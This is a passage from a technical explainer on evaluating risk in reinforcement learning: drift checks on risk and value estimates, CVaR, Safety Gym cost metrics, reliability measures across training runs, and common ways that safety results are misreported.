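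If a learned estimate is half the true risk for every machine still running, the averages become 0.136, 0.186, 0.231 and 0.271. This systematic rise means that the early estimates were too low, whereas a systematic fall would mean they were too high. The engineer can run this check without knowing the true risk in advance, because the final outcomes supply it.

A risk estimate can stay level on average and still be poor. If the true risk averaged over all starts is 0.05, an estimate that stays at 0.05 until the episode ends has no average drift, but it does not rise before a failure. The engineer should therefore also group the steps by state and check each group. In states where failure is close, the constant estimate would jump upward on average at the next step.

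The same property limits how often a correct estimate can give a false alarm. If the risk starts at 0.05, it can reach 0.5 in at most 10% of episodes, and at least half of those episodes must end in failure for the estimates to match the average outcome.

Some correct estimates drift because they measure something other than ρ. Di Castro and colleagues define a gambler's risk as the probability of bankruptcy within the next k rounds. With k = 1, a gambler who has $2 has no risk. After one round, the gambler has $1 or $3 with equal probability, so the risk is 0.5 or 0, averaging 0.25. The average risk has risen because the one-round window has moved forward. With a fixed deadline two rounds from the start, the average risk is 0.25 both before and after the first round. Discounted risk also drifts, rising on average by a factor of 1/γ per step until the episode ends.

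For value, the matching quantity is the reward collected so far plus the value of what remains:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ + γᵗV(sₜ)

This sum has no expected drift if V is correct, because V(s) equals the average of r + γV(s′). V(sₜ) alone usually drifts. For example, in a task with positive rewards and a fixed end, it falls as the agent collects the rewards.

CVaR has no such rule, even if the engineer adds the rewards collected so far. In the earlier example with two coin flips, the possible returns are 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the CVaR at 50% is 3. After the first flip, the CVaR is either 4 or 2, which still averages 3. After the second, the return is known and equals its own CVaR, so the average is 5. Averaged over episodes, a correct CVaR of the total return always rises from its starting value to the mean. For Fast at 5%, it rises from −20 to 8.5. This rise does not mean that the policy becomes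 safer during each episode.

A fixed target b allows an indirect check of the CVaR. The expected amount by which the total return falls below b is an ordinary expectation, so it should not drift, and neither should the probability that the return ends below b. For the entropic measure without discounting, e^(−β × (reward so far + entropic value of what remains)) has no drift.

### Training curves

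During training the policy itself changes, so drift in risk is expected and usually welcome. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. Each unsafe step costs 1. They plotted three quantities against the number of training steps:

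- the average return per episode
- the average cost per episode, which has to stay at or below 25
- the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs since training began divided by the number of steps

Episodes last 1,000 steps, so a cost rate of 0.025 means an average cost of 25 per training episode, which is exactly the limit. In their ranking, every agent that breaks the limit comes below every agent that meets it. Among those that meet it, one agent dominates another if it is at least as good on both return and cost rate and better on at least one of them.

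An average cost of 25 could mean 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or 1,000 in one episode out of 40.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate can hide instability and that averaging over a long run can hide early harm. Suppose an agent takes 100 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode during its first million training steps and 10 per episode after that. Its cost rate is 0.055 after two million steps and 0.019 after ten million. The later rate looks acceptable, but a plot of the total number of unsafe steps would show that it has grown from 110,000 to 190,000.

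*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes measures of how much performance varies during training, between training runs, and between episodes of a finished policy. For each, it measures the typical spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the worst cases by CVaR. For variation during training, it applies CVaR both to the change from one evaluation to the next and to the drawdown, the fall from the highest performance so far. If a policy scores 6, 5, 4 and 3 in successive evaluations, each drop is only 1, but the drawdown reaches 3.

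CVaR across training runs measures how bad an unlucky run of the algorithm is, which matters to someone who will train once and use the result. Someone who trains ten policies and uses one needs the CVaR across that policy's episodes instead.

Chan and colleagues found that good average performance did not imply reliability. On simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task, the algorithms SAC and TD3 had the best median performance but did relatively poorly on the reliability measures for finished policies. SAC was more reliable than TD3 during training, even though their medians were similar. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a better median than IQN but was less reliable on many of the measures.

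Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that the median score across Atari games needed 50 to 100 training runs to become reliable, while researchers typically reported 3 to 10. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games and drew smaller samples from the results. Even when they compared an algorithm with itself using two separate sets of 100 runs, the medians could differ by 20%.

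Their remedy is to report intervals. A program draws runs at random with replacement, separately for each game, recalculates the overall score, and repeats this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. This method worked well with 10 runs per game but gave intervals that were too narrow with 3. They also recommend plotting the fraction of runs that exceed each possible score. If one algorithm's curve is never below another's and is above it somewhere, the first algorithm is better, but on large sets of tasks the curves usually cross.

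An engineer can draw the same kind of curve for the episode returns of two policies. If the curves don't cross, every monotone measure that depends only on the return distribution ranks the same policy at least as high as the other. If they cross, the ranking can depend on the measure.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly keeps these plots and measures. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present a faster simulator for safe reinforcement learning, which makes repeated training practical. They use ten training runs with different random seeds, because the 95% intervals they show narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that. They test each final policy in 128 episodes. On each task, they rank as best the method with the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25, and they report violations during training separately. None of the seven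 safe methods was best across all tasks.

A strict cut-off makes the ranking easy to read, but it can exaggerate small differences. A method with an average cost of 24 counts as safe and one with 26 does not, even if their intervals overlap almost completely. The plotted costs are more informative than the count of wins.

*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still uses Chan and colleagues' measures, including the spread across training runs and the CVaR across test episodes of a fixed policy. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), training pauses every 1,000 steps to test the policy in 10 episodes that are not used for learning. Ten episodes may be enough to plot average return, but they are too few to plot failure probability, since a policy that fails in 10% of episodes has a 35% chance of passing all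 ten.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports 100% safety in tests of keeping a unicycle in its lane and flying a quadrotor through a loop. A perfect test record alone does not rule out rare failures. The paper's stronger guarantee comes from a proof that assumes known, deterministic dynamics.

### Reports that mislead

One common error is to report the learner's own estimates as if they were test results. The learner uses these estimates to choose actions and policies, so it tends to choose the ones it has overrated. Fresh test results are biased in the same way if the engineer uses them to choose a policy. Suppose ten saved versions of a policy all fail in 5% of episodes. If the engineer tests each in 100 episodes and reports the safest, its measured failure rate will be only about 2% on average. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar effect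 for returns, where reporting the maximum score instead of the final one changed results by more than the real differences between algorithms. Testing the chosen policy again in new episodes avoids this bias.

Comparing values at unequal risk is also misleading. Ray and colleagues averaged results over 18 environments and scaled them so that an unconstrained algorithm scores 1. Constrained policy optimisation had a return of 0.78, and TRPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty during training, had 0.33. But the cost above the limit, as a share of the unconstrained algorithm's, was 59% for constrained policy optimisation and about 2% for TRPO-Lagrangian, so the higher return is not evidence of a better algorithm. A fair comparison would adjust both methods to the same measured risk, or plot several settings of each and compare the frontiers.

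Averages over seeds can hide policies that fail. Suppose eight of ten training runs produce a policy with a failure probability of 0.01 and two produce one with 0.5. The mean is 0.108, which describes none of the ten policies. The interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend for scores, drops the top and bottom quarters and gives 0.01. Dropping extreme runs is sensible when one lucky score would distort an average return, but here it hides the two policies most likely to fail. A plot with one point per seed would show both groups.

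Per-seed results can also show that an improvement is mostly noise. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports each seed's mean cost, violation rate and catastrophe rate, where a catastrophe is an episode whose cost exceeds four times the limit. On one driving task, a new method had a catastrophe rate of 12.7%, compared with 13.2% for the standard one. It was better in four of six matched pairs of runs and worse in two. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about a third of the time.

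Finally, a report may give the risk of the finished policy but leave out the failures that occurred during training. Two algorithms can both end with a failure probability of 0.01 after one has crashed 50 times and the other 5,000 times. Tests at the end can't distinguish them, and tests during training may miss many of the crashes if they switch off the agent's random exploratory actions. The extra crashes only waste computing time in a simulator, but they can injure people when the robot is real, so the report should include the total number of failures since training began.
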